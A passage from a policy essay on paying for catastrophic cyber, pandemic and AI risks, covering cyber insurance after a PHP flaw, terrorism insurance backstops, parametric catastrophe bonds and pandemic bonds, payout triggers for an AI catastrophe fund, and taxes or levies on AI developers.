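The rating agency AM Best said the PHP flaws highlighted the potential for losses to accumulate across many policyholders, a worry that has long made insurers reluctant to take on more cyber risk, as Howard (2026) reports in *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*. Two weeks after the flaws were announced, however, insurers had not received many claims, according to Hinton (2026) in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*.

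Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer of the cyber insurer Coalition, expects claims to come later. Henriques says that crashing a vulnerable server is easy, but taking control of it takes weeks or months, and the victim files a claim only after a ransom note or data theft. CyberCube also expects a long series of losses that shrinks as organisations install the fixes, rather than a single catastrophe. The delay is plausible, although Coalition sells cyber insurance and has an interest in keeping customers worried. The small number of claims in early November therefore doesn't show that the emergency cost little.

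Henriques' explanation also suggests that losses from shared software are less correlated than its market share implies. Organisations run different versions of PHP, from different vendors and with different settings, so an exploit that works on one setup often fails on another. AI could erode this accidental protection by making it easy to adapt an exploit to each setup. Hinton cites a claim by the training company OffSec that researchers at Wiz used AI to do in a week what once took a top team months.

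Organisations that took their sites offline as a precaution may have lost income without suffering an attack. Snape (2026), in *PHP flaws put US cyber brokers on alert over shutdown coverage*, reports doubts about whether policies pay for such losses. If they don't, a shop has a financial reason to stay online despite the risk, which also exposes its customers to data theft. Covering any shutdown that a government agency had urged would remove that reason, but a single official warning could then produce thousands of claims.

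Some insurance policies already encourage fast repair. The insurer Chubb offers a clause that gives customers 45 days to fix a published flaw, after which they bear a growing share of any loss from it. Counting from 21 October, the 45 days for the PHP flaw ended on 5 December. The median company that the rating agency Moody's follows takes 87 days to fix half of its known exploited flaws, so if Chubb's customers are similar, many will have missed that date.

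### Does insurance make firms more careful?

Economists worry that insurance creates moral hazard, which means that the insured take less care because someone else will bear the loss. For example, a firm might stop testing its backups once it has a policy.

Pain and Romanosky's best evidence comes from Dingchen Ning of the University of St Gallen, who studied contracts that one of the largest American insurance brokers sold between 2019 and 2022. Firms with worse security were more likely to buy insurance, but Ning found no sign in outside security scores or later incidents that buying it made a firm riskier. This is encouraging, but insurers were demanding better security in those years after a surge in ransomware, which may have offset any carelessness that insurance encouraged. A scan from outside also can't detect that a firm has stopped testing its backups.

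Ning also found that insurers did little to reward better security with lower premiums. Security scores had no meaningful effect on what small firms paid. Insurers relied on self-assessment questionnaires, although outside scores may predict claims better, and they limited their own risk mainly by capping cover. Low caps further weaken a firm's incentive to invest in security. Pain and Romanosky point out that saving $10,000 on a policy that pays at most $100,000 is unlikely to persuade a firm to spend $100,000 on security.

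Survey results are more encouraging. In one survey, 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them, and in another, 76% had spent more on defence in order to apply for cover. However, security companies ran both surveys, and a company can buy a product without becoming much harder to attack.

Cyber insurers refuse some applicants who lack basic protections, and in March 2024 they warned policyholders about a dangerous flaw in Citrix software and told them how to fix it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, therefore goes a little too far in concluding that cyber insurance isn't improving behaviour. FDD (2026) used that conclusion as part of its case for federal help in comments to the US Treasury in May. Insurers also pay for specialists who help victims recover, and these crisis services make up about 52% of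 claims spending. A small clinic that could never employ a forensic investigator can get one through its policy. For such organisations, insurance probably helps more with recovery than with prevention, provided they know what their policy covers. In one survey, nearly a third of respondents didn't know that theirs included free help with managing risk.

### How terrorism backstops work

When private insurers withdraw from a risk, a government can offer a backstop, which is a promise to pay insured losses above a set level. The main precedents are for terrorism. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 prices, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, paid about two-thirds of this. Both reinsurers and insurers then began excluding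 terrorism. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 because it feared that construction would stall without cover.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the federal government to share the losses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* explains how this works. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year in premiums on the types of policy the Act covers, and an attack costs it $700 million.

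1. The Treasury secretary must certify the attack as terrorism, which requires more than $5 million in losses. Insured losses from certified attacks must also exceed $200 million across the industry that year.
2. The insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its premiums, here $200 million.
3. The government pays 80% of the remaining $500 million, or $400 million, and the insurer pays the other $100 million.
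4. The Treasury then recovers money through a surcharge on business policies. For payments it has to recover, the surcharge must raise 140% of the amount, or $560 million if that applies to the whole $400 million.

If insured losses in a year pass $100 billion, neither the government nor the insurers have to pay the excess, and policyholders bear it.

After Irish Republican Army bombs in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism, British insurers and the government set up Pool Re in 1993. Insurers pay premiums into a common fund, and the Treasury lends money if the fund runs out.

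| | US programme | Pool Re |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Treasury certification and $200 million of industry losses | Treasury certification and losses above the insurers' own share |
| What insurers keep | 20% of premiums, then 20% of further losses | A set amount, after which the common fund pays |
| Cap on state support | Payments stop once insured losses reach $100 billion a year | None |
| Charge before an attack | None | Insurers pay the pool, which pays the Treasury |
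| Repayment afterwards | Surcharge on business policies | From the pool's future income |
| Use so far | Never triggered | Fund has paid over £600 million, without drawing on the Treasury |

Both schemes seem to have kept cover available. *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)*, from the Congressional Research Service, notes that terrorism insurance became widely available and largely affordable after 2002, but that insurers have made little apparent progress towards managing without federal help. Congress designed the programme to last three years. *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034* (Hemenway, 2026) quotes an insurance lobbyist who says the programme has supported a quarter-century of building "at no cost to the taxpayers". Taxpayers have paid no cash, but a promise to cover tens of billions of dollars is valuable. Insurers have collected about $64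 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003, and the government has charged them nothing for that promise.

The federal terrorism insurance programme expires at the end of 2027, and its renewal looks likely. The House voted 373 to 15 in June to extend it to 2034, and the Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on 28 September (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Newsroom America lists terrorism insurance among the bills due for a House vote on 8 December.

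### Proposals for a cyber backstop

The American programme already covers some cyberattacks, but only those that count as terrorism, which under the Act means the attacker must be trying to coerce the public or influence the government. Ransomware attacks carried out for money and accidents such as CrowdStrike's outage would not qualify, however large the losses. Certification is also slow and uncertain. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and the House's renewal bill would tighten the certification deadlines, according to Recamara (2026), in *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*.

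FDD therefore wants a separate federal programme for cyber reinsurance. Payouts would depend on total losses, insurers would bear a defined share of them, and the government's liability would be capped. A recoupment mechanism would protect taxpayers. The programme would cover only risks that insurers already accept, which limits its cost but would leave out many of the war and infrastructure losses they fear most.

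Congress would have to create the programme, and FDD asked the Treasury to recommend it. The main conclusions of the Federal Insurance Office's June report do not include that recommendation. The report says only that cyber losses range from routine to catastrophic and that this complicates using the terrorism programme.

In Britain, Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyber-terrorism since 2018, such as a fire that a hacker starts by tampering with industrial controls, but it has no general cyber scheme. In 2024, the broker Marsh McLennan and the insurer Zurich called for governments and insurers to share catastrophic cyber losses. They may be right, but both would gain from a larger insurance market, so the design of any scheme is important.

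### The rescue of Jaguar Land Rover

A government may end up paying for losses even if it has made no formal commitment to cover them. A cyberattack at the end of August 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers. The company reportedly had no cyber insurance at the time.

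In late September the British government announced that it would guarantee a £1.5 billion bank loan to the company, using an existing scheme for exporters that has nothing to do with encouraging good cyber security. The expected cost of the guarantee was far less than £1.5 billion. If there was a 2% chance that the company would default and repay nothing, the expected cost was £30 million, before subtracting any fee the company paid. Suppliers had to hope that the company would pass the money on to them.

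Marks & Spencer, a retailer hacked earlier the same year, received £100 million from its insurers against an expected loss of about £300 million, and it got no government guarantee. A finance director comparing the two cases might question whether insurance is worth the premiums. The carmaker still lost far more than insurance would have cost, so no company would choose to follow its example. But other large employers can see from the rescue that government help is possible, while small suppliers have no such assurance.

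A government that can't credibly refuse to rescue such a company could at least publish its terms beforehand. For instance, it could charge higher fees to firms without insurance or tested backups, and require them to pay their suppliers first.

### Support or subsidy?

Supporters of a government backstop can argue that it lowers premiums by reducing the capital an insurer must hold. In the example where one flaw hits a fifth of 10,000 customers, suppose the government pays everything above $500 million. The insurer then needs much less capital and can charge about $12,200 per policy instead of $28,000. The government's expected cost is 1% × $1.58 billion = $15.8 million a year, or $1,580 per policy. If the government adds that to the price so that taxpayers don't subsidise the cover, customers pay about $13,800, still less than half the original premium. Most of the saving arises because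 the government can borrow after a disaster, while an insurer has to have the money ready.

Critics reply that governments rarely charge the right price. The US flood insurance programme undercharged many risky homes for decades and owes the Treasury more than $20 billion, even after Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. Carelessness is also a bigger danger with cyber risk than with terrorism, because the owner of an office tower can do little about hijackers, while a company can test its backups and divide its network so that an intruder can't reach everything.

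The critics are right about a free backstop like the American one. Its surcharge falls on business policyholders in general, so careful firms would help to pay for careless ones. Several conditions would meet much of the objection:

- The government charges insurers in advance, and charges more for those whose customers have worse defences.
- Insurers and customers keep a share of every loss, however large the event.
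- Customers qualify only if they have basic protections that an outsider has checked, since questionnaires are a poor test.
- Support begins only after very large total losses, so ordinary ransomware remains a private cost.

The third condition would exclude many of the small towns and clinics that most need help, unless grants paid for the protections first. The conditions also can't make a policyholder responsible for a flaw that nobody knew about. A careful policyholder can reduce the damage from such a flaw, but only the people who maintain the software can remove it, and they aren't usually party to the policy.

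A government backstop could give the finance ministry its own reason to pay for repairs to shared software, which the 10,000 customers have each left to someone else. If the government had to pay $1.58 billion when a flaw in that software caused widespread losses, halving the 1% annual chance of that happening would save it an average of $7.9 million a year, about ten times what the PHP Foundation spent in 2025.

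## Money arranged before a catastrophe: pooled and contingent funds

A government backstop pays claims on insurance policies, but after a catastrophe governments also have to open emergency clinics, restore power and feed people who had no insurance, often before anyone has counted the damage. They can appeal for money for this work afterward or arrange contingent finance, which is money agreed in advance and released when a defined event occurs.

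Appeals are slow because the steps happen in sequence. Officials estimate the damage, donors argue over shares, ministers find the money, legislatures may have to vote, and lawyers draw up agreements. Daniel Clarke, who directed the Centre for Disaster Protection, reports in *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* (2020) that over the previous decade the World Bank's Crisis Response Window, an emergency fund for poor countries, took an average of 398 days from the start of a crisis to pay its first dollar. Contingent finance gets most of these steps done before the event.

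Delay is especially expensive when the harm grows by itself. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cites World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that an effective response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that.

Donors still tend to pay late, repeating the cycle of panic and neglect. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* attributes this to political and behavioural incentives to respond to visible need rather than agree funding in advance for a pandemic that may never come.

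### How a scheme works

A contingent fund has four parts:

- **Contributors** put in the money. They may be taxpayers, aid donors, governments that pay premiums, investors, or an industry that pays a levy.
- **The trigger** is the event that releases the money. A parametric trigger is a measured quantity, such as wind speed or a death count, so nobody has to assess the damage first.
- **The payout rule** fixes how much each recipient gets.
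- **The plan for use** settles who will spend the money, and on what.

Parametric triggers are fast, but they create basis risk, the chance that a trigger pays nothing when there is damage, or pays when there is none. Suppose a country has a 5% chance each year of a seriously damaging hurricane. It buys $100 million of cover that pays if the wind at its main airport passes 200 km/h. Some hurricanes wreck the coast and miss the airport, while others hit the airport and do little harm elsewhere. The yearly chances are:

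| | Serious damage | No serious damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cover pays | 4% | 1% |
| Cover doesn't pay | 1% | 94% |

The country gets nothing after one in five serious hurricanes. It could lower the threshold to 180 km/h, which would give it a 4.8% chance each year of a payout with serious damage and a 3% chance of a payout without it. But if investors charge twice the average payout, the yearly price rises from $10 million to $15.6 million. For the extra $5.6 million, the country gets an average of $2.8 million a year more in payouts, of which only $800,000 comes when it needs the money. It would probably do better to save the $5.6 million.

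### The pandemic bonds

The best-known attempt to arrange money in advance for a catastrophe other than a natural disaster was the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. After the Ebola outbreak that began in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people, Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, wanted money that could be sent out as soon as the first cases of the next Ebola outbreak appeared.

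In 2017 the Bank sold investors $320 million of three-year bonds, modelled on catastrophe bonds. After a qualifying outbreak, investors would lose some or all of their money, and the Bank would pass it to poor countries. The Bank also agreed $105 million of swaps, contracts with reinsurers that worked like insurance. Donors, chiefly Germany and Japan, paid the premiums. The terms come from the World Bank (2017) and the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020):

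| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | New influenza, coronaviruses | Ebola and similar viruses, coronaviruses, three other fevers |
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Bond interest above LIBOR, a benchmark rate | 6.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Share available for a coronavirus | 16.67% | All |
| Most it could pay for a coronavirus | $45.84 million | $150 million |

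The facility therefore had $425 million of cover, but could pay only $195.84 million for a coronavirus, however bad the pandemic. Before it paid anything, all of these conditions had to hold at once:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, counted on a rolling basis, and laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the total.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.
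- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Cases in those countries were growing exponentially, by a formula that needed two weeks of data.

Under the contract, the COVID-19 outbreak began on 31 December 2019. AIR Worldwide, the firm that checked the conditions, reported that the pandemic had met them all on 16 April 2020, 107 days after that start date and more than five weeks after WHO had called it a pandemic. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided the full $195.84 million among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020), countries waited until mid-May for payouts, and the last of the money arrived by the end of September.

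Conor Meenan, a specialist in disaster finance, attributes much of the delay to the growth formula. Meenan adds in *The future of pandemic financing* that the bonds might easily not have paid at all if reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

That had already happened with the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed almost 2,300 people. The cover would have paid $45 million at 250 confirmed deaths, and more as the toll rose, but only if at least 20 people had also died in a second country. Uganda recorded only a few deaths, so investors kept their money. The facility also had a "cash window" of donors' money that officials could spend at their discretion. It paid $11.4 million for an earlier Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for this one.

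### Were the bonds a mistake?

Investors in the World Bank's pandemic bonds earned $96 million in interest before the bonds paid out, according to *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020). They then lost $132.5 million of their capital, so as a group they ended about $36 million behind. Reinsurers paid another $63.3 million, bringing the total that poor countries received to $195.84 million. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for the bonds and swaps together.

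Cover that turned out well may still have been a bad purchase given the odds when it was bought, so the comparison that defenders emphasize doesn't show that it was good value. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the campaign group Global Health Advocates that the cover cost $39 million a year in premiums and fees and had an expected payout of $20 million. On those figures, donors could expect to get back about 51 cents for each dollar.

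Paying more than the expected payout can be sensible for someone who couldn't otherwise bear the loss, but the World Bank could have borne it easily. Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, compared the bonds to insuring a toaster. The Center for Global Development points out that the Bank's yearly lending had changed by more than the total cover in eight of the previous nine years. By early April 2020, the Bank had already committed around $10 billion of new money to poor countries for COVID-19, while the bonds' payout formula had still not been met.

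Clarke accepts that the facility was too slow and did nothing to prepare health systems to use the money, but thinks the Bank should have improved the scheme instead of dropping it. A contract with investors still pays when politicians change their minds, as the United States did in 2020 when it suspended its contributions to WHO. Clarke would have used a simpler trigger that paid for small outbreaks, accepting some false alarms. Kim told Alloway that the sum was the most the Bank could raise at the time.

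The case for contingent finance is stronger than the case for these bonds. Clarke's 398 days show that poor countries need faster money, but the bonds were designed to take more than three months to pay out, and the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank’s Early Support to Addressing COVID-19* called the facility's funding "small and not rapid". In the facility's favour, the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the bonds paid, so for many of them the money came fairly early. However, Meenan notes that those cases came from 59 countries, so signs of a severe crisis had been clear for some time.

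The Bank let the bonds and swaps lapse in July 2020, told the *Financial Times* it had no plans for a second version, and closed the facility on 30 April 2021.

### Storms, droughts and Jamaica's bond

Parametric finance has worked better for hurricanes. The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF) has pooled its members' hurricane, earthquake and rainfall risks since 2007. By November 2025 it had made 81 payouts totalling $462 million, according to Reinsurance News.

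Jamaica combines this pool with savings, credit lines and its own catastrophe bond. Savings cover small, frequent damage, which spares the government from paying someone else to take on that risk. Loans agreed in advance come next, and insurance covers rare disasters that would exhaust both.

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. The World Bank (2025) estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion, or 41% of the country's yearly output. CCRIF reports that the pool announced a $70.8 million payout for the hurricane three days after landfall and paid the first $8 million on 3 November. A further $21.1 million for heavy rain brought the total to $91.9 million.

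Jamaica's $150 million catastrophe bond took a little longer to pay out. Its trigger was based on the storm's path and central pressure, which falls as a hurricane gets stronger. On 7 November, the World Bank announced a full payout (World Bank, 2025), and the bond paid on 1 December, 34 days after landfall (World Bank, *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane*, 2025).

The pool and the bond together covered less than 3% of the physical damage. On the day the bond paid, five international lenders announced up to $6.7 billion over three years, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica Secures a Package of US$6.7 Billion over Three Years* (2025). Contingent finance paid for the first weeks, but Jamaica still had to appeal for money to rebuild.

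Jamaica secured $200 million of cover for four years through a new catastrophe bond in May 2026. According to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), the map used to determine payouts now has 19 boxes, each with its own air pressure threshold. If a storm crosses a box with a pressure below that threshold, the bond pays Jamaica at least 30% of the money, and more for stronger storms.

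Investors receive 6.75% a year, or $13.5 million, for bearing the risk. The expected payout is 2.48% a year, or about $5 million, so Jamaica can expect back only 37 cents for each dollar it pays, which is worse than the estimate for the pandemic bonds. The purchase is still easier to defend, because a hurricane can damage Jamaica's economy badly enough to make borrowing difficult just when the government needs cash. The cover is worth buying if a dollar soon after a hurricane is worth at least 2.7 ordinary dollars to Jamaica. That is plausible if the money repairs a hospital's power supply in the first month, but less so if it goes into a three-year building programme.

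### When the trigger misses

Jamaica's previous bond had paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in July 2024. Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that it would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 km further north or its central pressure had been 10 millibars lower. Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's estimated that the pressure missed the trigger by only one or two millibars, according to Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024). A group of countries vulnerable to climate change called for more flexible triggers. The World Bank replied that bonds that paid more often would cost more, as in the airport example.

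Meenan doesn't consider Beryl a case of basis risk. Jamaica's bond covered losses expected about once in 42 years, and Beryl was only the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years relative to the economy. It cost the government $85 million to $200 million, which Jamaica could cover with other money. This seems right, but if investors keep $150 million after a national disaster, voters may not be persuaded by the explanation that the bond was meant for rarer losses.

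Malawi's pooled insurance failed during the 2015–16 drought. The country had paid about $5 million for drought cover from African Risk Capacity, a pool set up by the African Union, but the pool's model found too few people affected for a payout, although 6.7 million Malawians were short of food. Intelligent Insurer's *African Risk to pay-out $8m for drought after risk model is recalibrated* reports that the model had assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, but farmers had switched to a 90-day variety. In November 2016 the pool agreed to pay about $8.1 million once it had approved the government's plan for spending it (African Risk Capacity, 2016). The money came nine months after Malawi declared an emergency, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*.

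| Scheme and event | Wait for cash | Sum | Compared with the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean pool, Melissa | 6 days for the first part | $91.9 million | 1% of physical damage |
| Jamaica's bond, Melissa | 34 days | $150 million | 1.7% of physical damage |
| Pandemic bonds, COVID-19 | About 19 weeks | $195.84 million | $3.1 million per country |
| African pool, Malawi drought | 9 months | $8.1 million | $1.21 per person short of food |

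The schemes that paid out fastest measured the hazard itself. Weather agencies record a storm's pressure as it passes, but counting deaths or hungry people takes weeks. It also depends on health services and models that may be weakest in the places that most need help.

### Building capacity before the event

The pandemic facility could not pay for preparation, or help a country whose neighbour had an outbreak until that country had cases of its own. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, instead gives poorer countries grants for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers before an outbreak begins.

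Tacheva and colleagues report World Bank and WHO estimates that pandemic preparedness needs $31.1 billion a year, of which $10.5 billion would have to come from new foreign aid. By early 2025 the Pandemic Fund had raised $1.85 billion, less than a fifth of the new aid needed for one year. Countries asked for about eight times as much as its first funding round offered.

These figures show strong demand, but free money always attracts applicants. The estimate of need lists what purchases would cost without calculating what each would save. Tacheva and colleagues also doubt the usual claims about returns on preparedness. A better case for more money would rest on a comparison of how quickly countries with and without grants detected their next outbreaks.

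Vaccine research suits a pool better still, because one successful vaccine can protect every country. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), founded in 2017 by governments and charities, pays for vaccines against diseases that offer companies little profit. Before COVID-19 appeared, it had supported Oxford University's work on a vaccine for MERS, another coronavirus, and Oxford used the same technology for its COVID-19 vaccine. CEPI announced its first three COVID-19 vaccine projects on 23 January 2020, 12 weeks before the pandemic bonds met their conditions. It could move quickly because it already had money, staff and research partners. But when CEPI asked donors for $3.5 billion in 2022, during the pandemic, they pledged about $1.5 billion.

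The International Finance Facility for Immunisation makes such pledges harder to withdraw. It sells bonds backed by governments' legally binding promises to pay over many years, so it can fund vaccines before those payments arrive. It raised about $9.7 billion from 2006 to mid-2024. Tacheva and colleagues note that most evidence for its success comes from the facility and its partners. Still, binding promises make it harder for later governments to divert the money, as Congress did with some of Project BioShield's funds.

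### Cyber responders and shared evidence

After a large cyberattack, money may not buy much help because victims compete for the same few specialists. The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, therefore created a Cybersecurity Reserve of private companies that agree in advance to respond to serious incidents. A member state can ask for help, and officials decide whether to send it. If the responders aren't needed, governments can use their time for preparation, such as testing a hospital's defences, whereas Jamaica's premiums buy only financial cover in a year without a disaster.

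The EU gave its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, €36 million to run the reserve for three years. If all of it went to responders at €2,000 a day each, it would buy 6,000 days of work a year. An incident that needs ten people for a month takes about 300 days of work, so the reserve could handle around 20 a year. That would help with separate attacks on hospitals in different countries, but it would be far too little if one flaw let criminals into 200 hospitals in the same week.

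Most pooled funds for AI and cyber risk are smaller still and are spent before an attack. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) lists two examples. The Common Good Cyber Fund, which combines money from a foundation and five foreign ministries, expected to award at least $3.5 million in 2026 to non-profits that strengthen cyber defence. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists finance, began with just over $10 million.

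The white paper, published in July with the French research centre CeSIA, argues that independent research on AI-enabled attacks is not clearly the responsibility of either AI safety funders or cybersecurity funders. It proposes faster ways to pay for this work and a joint list of research priorities agreed by researchers and funders. Each funder would keep control of its own budget, so the proposal would coordinate funding without creating a common fund that could pay out in an emergency.

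The paper's most convincing concern is that research funding moves too slowly. An American philanthropist told its researchers that getting from a call for proposals to payment takes five months at best. As of early 2026, the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. A project designed around today's models could therefore receive its first payment when models can handle tasks twice as long. Funders could avoid some of this delay by setting up contingent funds for gathering evidence, with research teams approved in advance and money released when a new model appears.

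The paper's figures on the shortage of money are less useful, because they are inconsistent and don't show what another dollar of research would achieve. The paper says that $400 goes into advancing AI for every philanthropic dollar spent on AI safety and security, but its footnote compares hundreds of billions of dollars with about $200 million, which would be a ratio of at least 1,000 to one.

### What could trigger a fund for AI catastrophes?

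A fund that pays after an AI catastrophe would need a trigger that people can measure quickly and agree on. No candidate does as well as a storm's central pressure:

| Possible trigger | When it could release money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official finding that AI caused the harm | After months or years | Investigators may disagree or never know |
| Insured losses | After months | Misses victims without insurance |
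| Deaths | After days or weeks | Waits for people to die, and the cause may be unclear |
| Number of hospitals offline | Within hours | Attackers and victims can influence it |
| A freely available model passing a hacking test | Before any attack | The attack may never come |

Payouts from the fund probably shouldn't depend on whether AI was involved. The British prime minister and Downing Street gave different accounts of AI's role in the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and a hospital needs the same help whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious code. A shared index of attacks might eventually provide a trigger for payouts. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the evidence gap on AI misuse in cyberspace* said its first AI-Cyber Threat Index would appear in November 2026. But an index that helps governments follow a trend may not be precise enough to trigger a $100 million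 payout.

The hacking test would be a suitable trigger for releasing money for preparation. For example, a fund could release grants for offline backups as soon as testers found that an open-weight model could break into a well-defended network. Some false alarms would be acceptable, because the backups would also help against ordinary criminals.

Money for recovery is harder to arrange because an attacker, unlike a hurricane, can read the payout terms and plan around them. Suppose a fund pays $50 million when at least 50 hospitals lose their records systems for 24 hours. A gang with access to 60 hospitals could attack only 49, so that the victims get nothing and are under more pressure to pay a ransom. A hostile government could shut down records systems at 50 hospitals for just 24 hours to empty the fund before a more serious attack. A hospital that could restore its records after 22 hours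 would also have a reason to wait another two, so that it counts toward the 50.

Past attacks are also a poor guide to pricing this cover, because the fund itself may change what attackers do. Investors who can't estimate the odds of an attack will charge more or refuse to take part, as they might with any cyber catastrophe bond.

Better rules would remove some of these incentives. If the fund paid $1 million for each hospital, the gang would gain little by stopping at 49. Holding back half the money for later attacks would make the fund harder to drain. Counting ambulances sent elsewhere, as well as computers offline, would make the figures harder to fake. Officials could also control part of the money, as they did with the cash that reached Congo when the pandemic bonds could not pay out until enough people had died in Uganda. That would help in cases the rules didn't cover, but a hospital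 whose computers are down would again have to wait for officials to approve the money.

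## Charging AI developers for resilience

A fund for hospitals needs money before an attack, and the companies that build advanced AI are the obvious candidates to provide it, since they profit from models whose misuse and accidents cost other people money. A charge on developers could raise money for defences such as offline backups and give developers a reason to make safer models. Most proposals do one of these much better than the other.

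### What each kind of charge rewards

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing a harmful activity by the amount of harm it does to others. A levy is simpler than such a tax because it takes a fixed share of something easy to count, such as sales. The money it raises is reserved for a particular purpose. Liability makes a developer pay after its model has hurt someone. In an industry pool, all the developers share the cost when one of them causes a disaster.

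Suppose a careless developer with $10 billion of yearly sales causes outsiders an average of $200 million of harm a year. Spending $50 million a year on safety would cut the harm to $20 million, so society would gain $130 million. Whether the developer gains depends on the charge:

| Charge | Yearly cost if careless | Yearly cost if careful | Saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax equal to expected harm | $200 million | $20 million | $180 million |
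| Levy of 0.1% of sales | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Liability, if courts trace a quarter of the harm | $50 million | $5 million | $45 million |
| Pool of five equal members, the others harmless | $40 million | $4 million | $36 million |

Only the tax saves the developer more than the $50 million cost of the safety work. Liability would too if courts traced at least 28% of the harm. In the pool, the careless developer saves less than the work costs, but the other four members would save $144 million between them, so they have good reason to insist on the work if they can inspect one another.

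A levy based only on sales gives AI developers no incentive to make their systems safer, but it can pay for defences without anyone having to estimate each developer's risk. A tax based on risk requires a regulator who can tell a $200 million risk from a $20 million one, which nobody can do reliably for AI.

A cruder charge might be good enough. Suppose the government charged developers 1% of sales, or 0.4% if their models passed an outside safety test. The careless developer would save $60 million by passing, enough to pay for the work. As with security audits, though, developers might learn to pass the test without becoming much safer.

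### Revenue, tokens or computing power

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists tax options for American governments without recommending any of them. Ten fall on data centres and ten on AI companies and their products, and the rest cover chips, data, automation and the general tax system. A tax on profits would currently miss some of the most important developers. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't make a profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax.

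Revenue is easier to tax because it already appears in company accounts. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so a 0.1% levy would raise $68 million a year. That is almost equal to the annual shortfall of $69 million that IFP estimates for the US centre for AI standards. The money could instead buy $100,000 sets of offline backups for 680 hospitals, roughly a ninth of those in the United States. The charge looks affordable, but the amount it raises should not determine the size of the programme, because the levy would raise twice as much if Anthropic's sales doubled, whether or not hospitals needed twice as many backups.

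Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A company that sells medical note-taking software pays the same levy as one that sells a hacking agent if their sales are equal, and a developer that gives away a dangerous model pays nothing.

Tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, measure use more directly. But a fixed tax per token would soon become too large relative to the price. The AI Daily Brief summarises an objection that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. If a model costs $10 per million tokens, a tax of 10 cents per million adds 1%. After a 200-fold fall in price, the same tax adds 200%. Taxing the value of the tokens avoids this problem but closely resembles taxing revenue.

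Computing power is convenient to tax because a government can measure it before a model reaches the public. But taxing it would encourage developers to get the same abilities out of fewer chips, which would make dangerous models cheaper to build. Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that such a tax is about as bad as a tax can be by the usual economic standards. This is a strong objection to taxing computing power just to raise money. It would be weaker if harm rose with computing power, but a small model trained on virus data could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements.

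### Two bills in Congress

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax large AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever yields more. Casar says this stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token (quoted in TaxProf Blog). The rates would be 2% of token value and 3% of revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment above that (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

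At 3%, Anthropic alone would owe about $2 billion a year, 24 times what the standards centre needs. But the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and child care (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026)). Some of the infrastructure money might pay for sturdier water systems, but the sponsors' description doesn't reserve any for that. A company would owe the tax if it used an open-weight model to cut its workforce costs, but a criminal who downloaded the same model would owe nothing.

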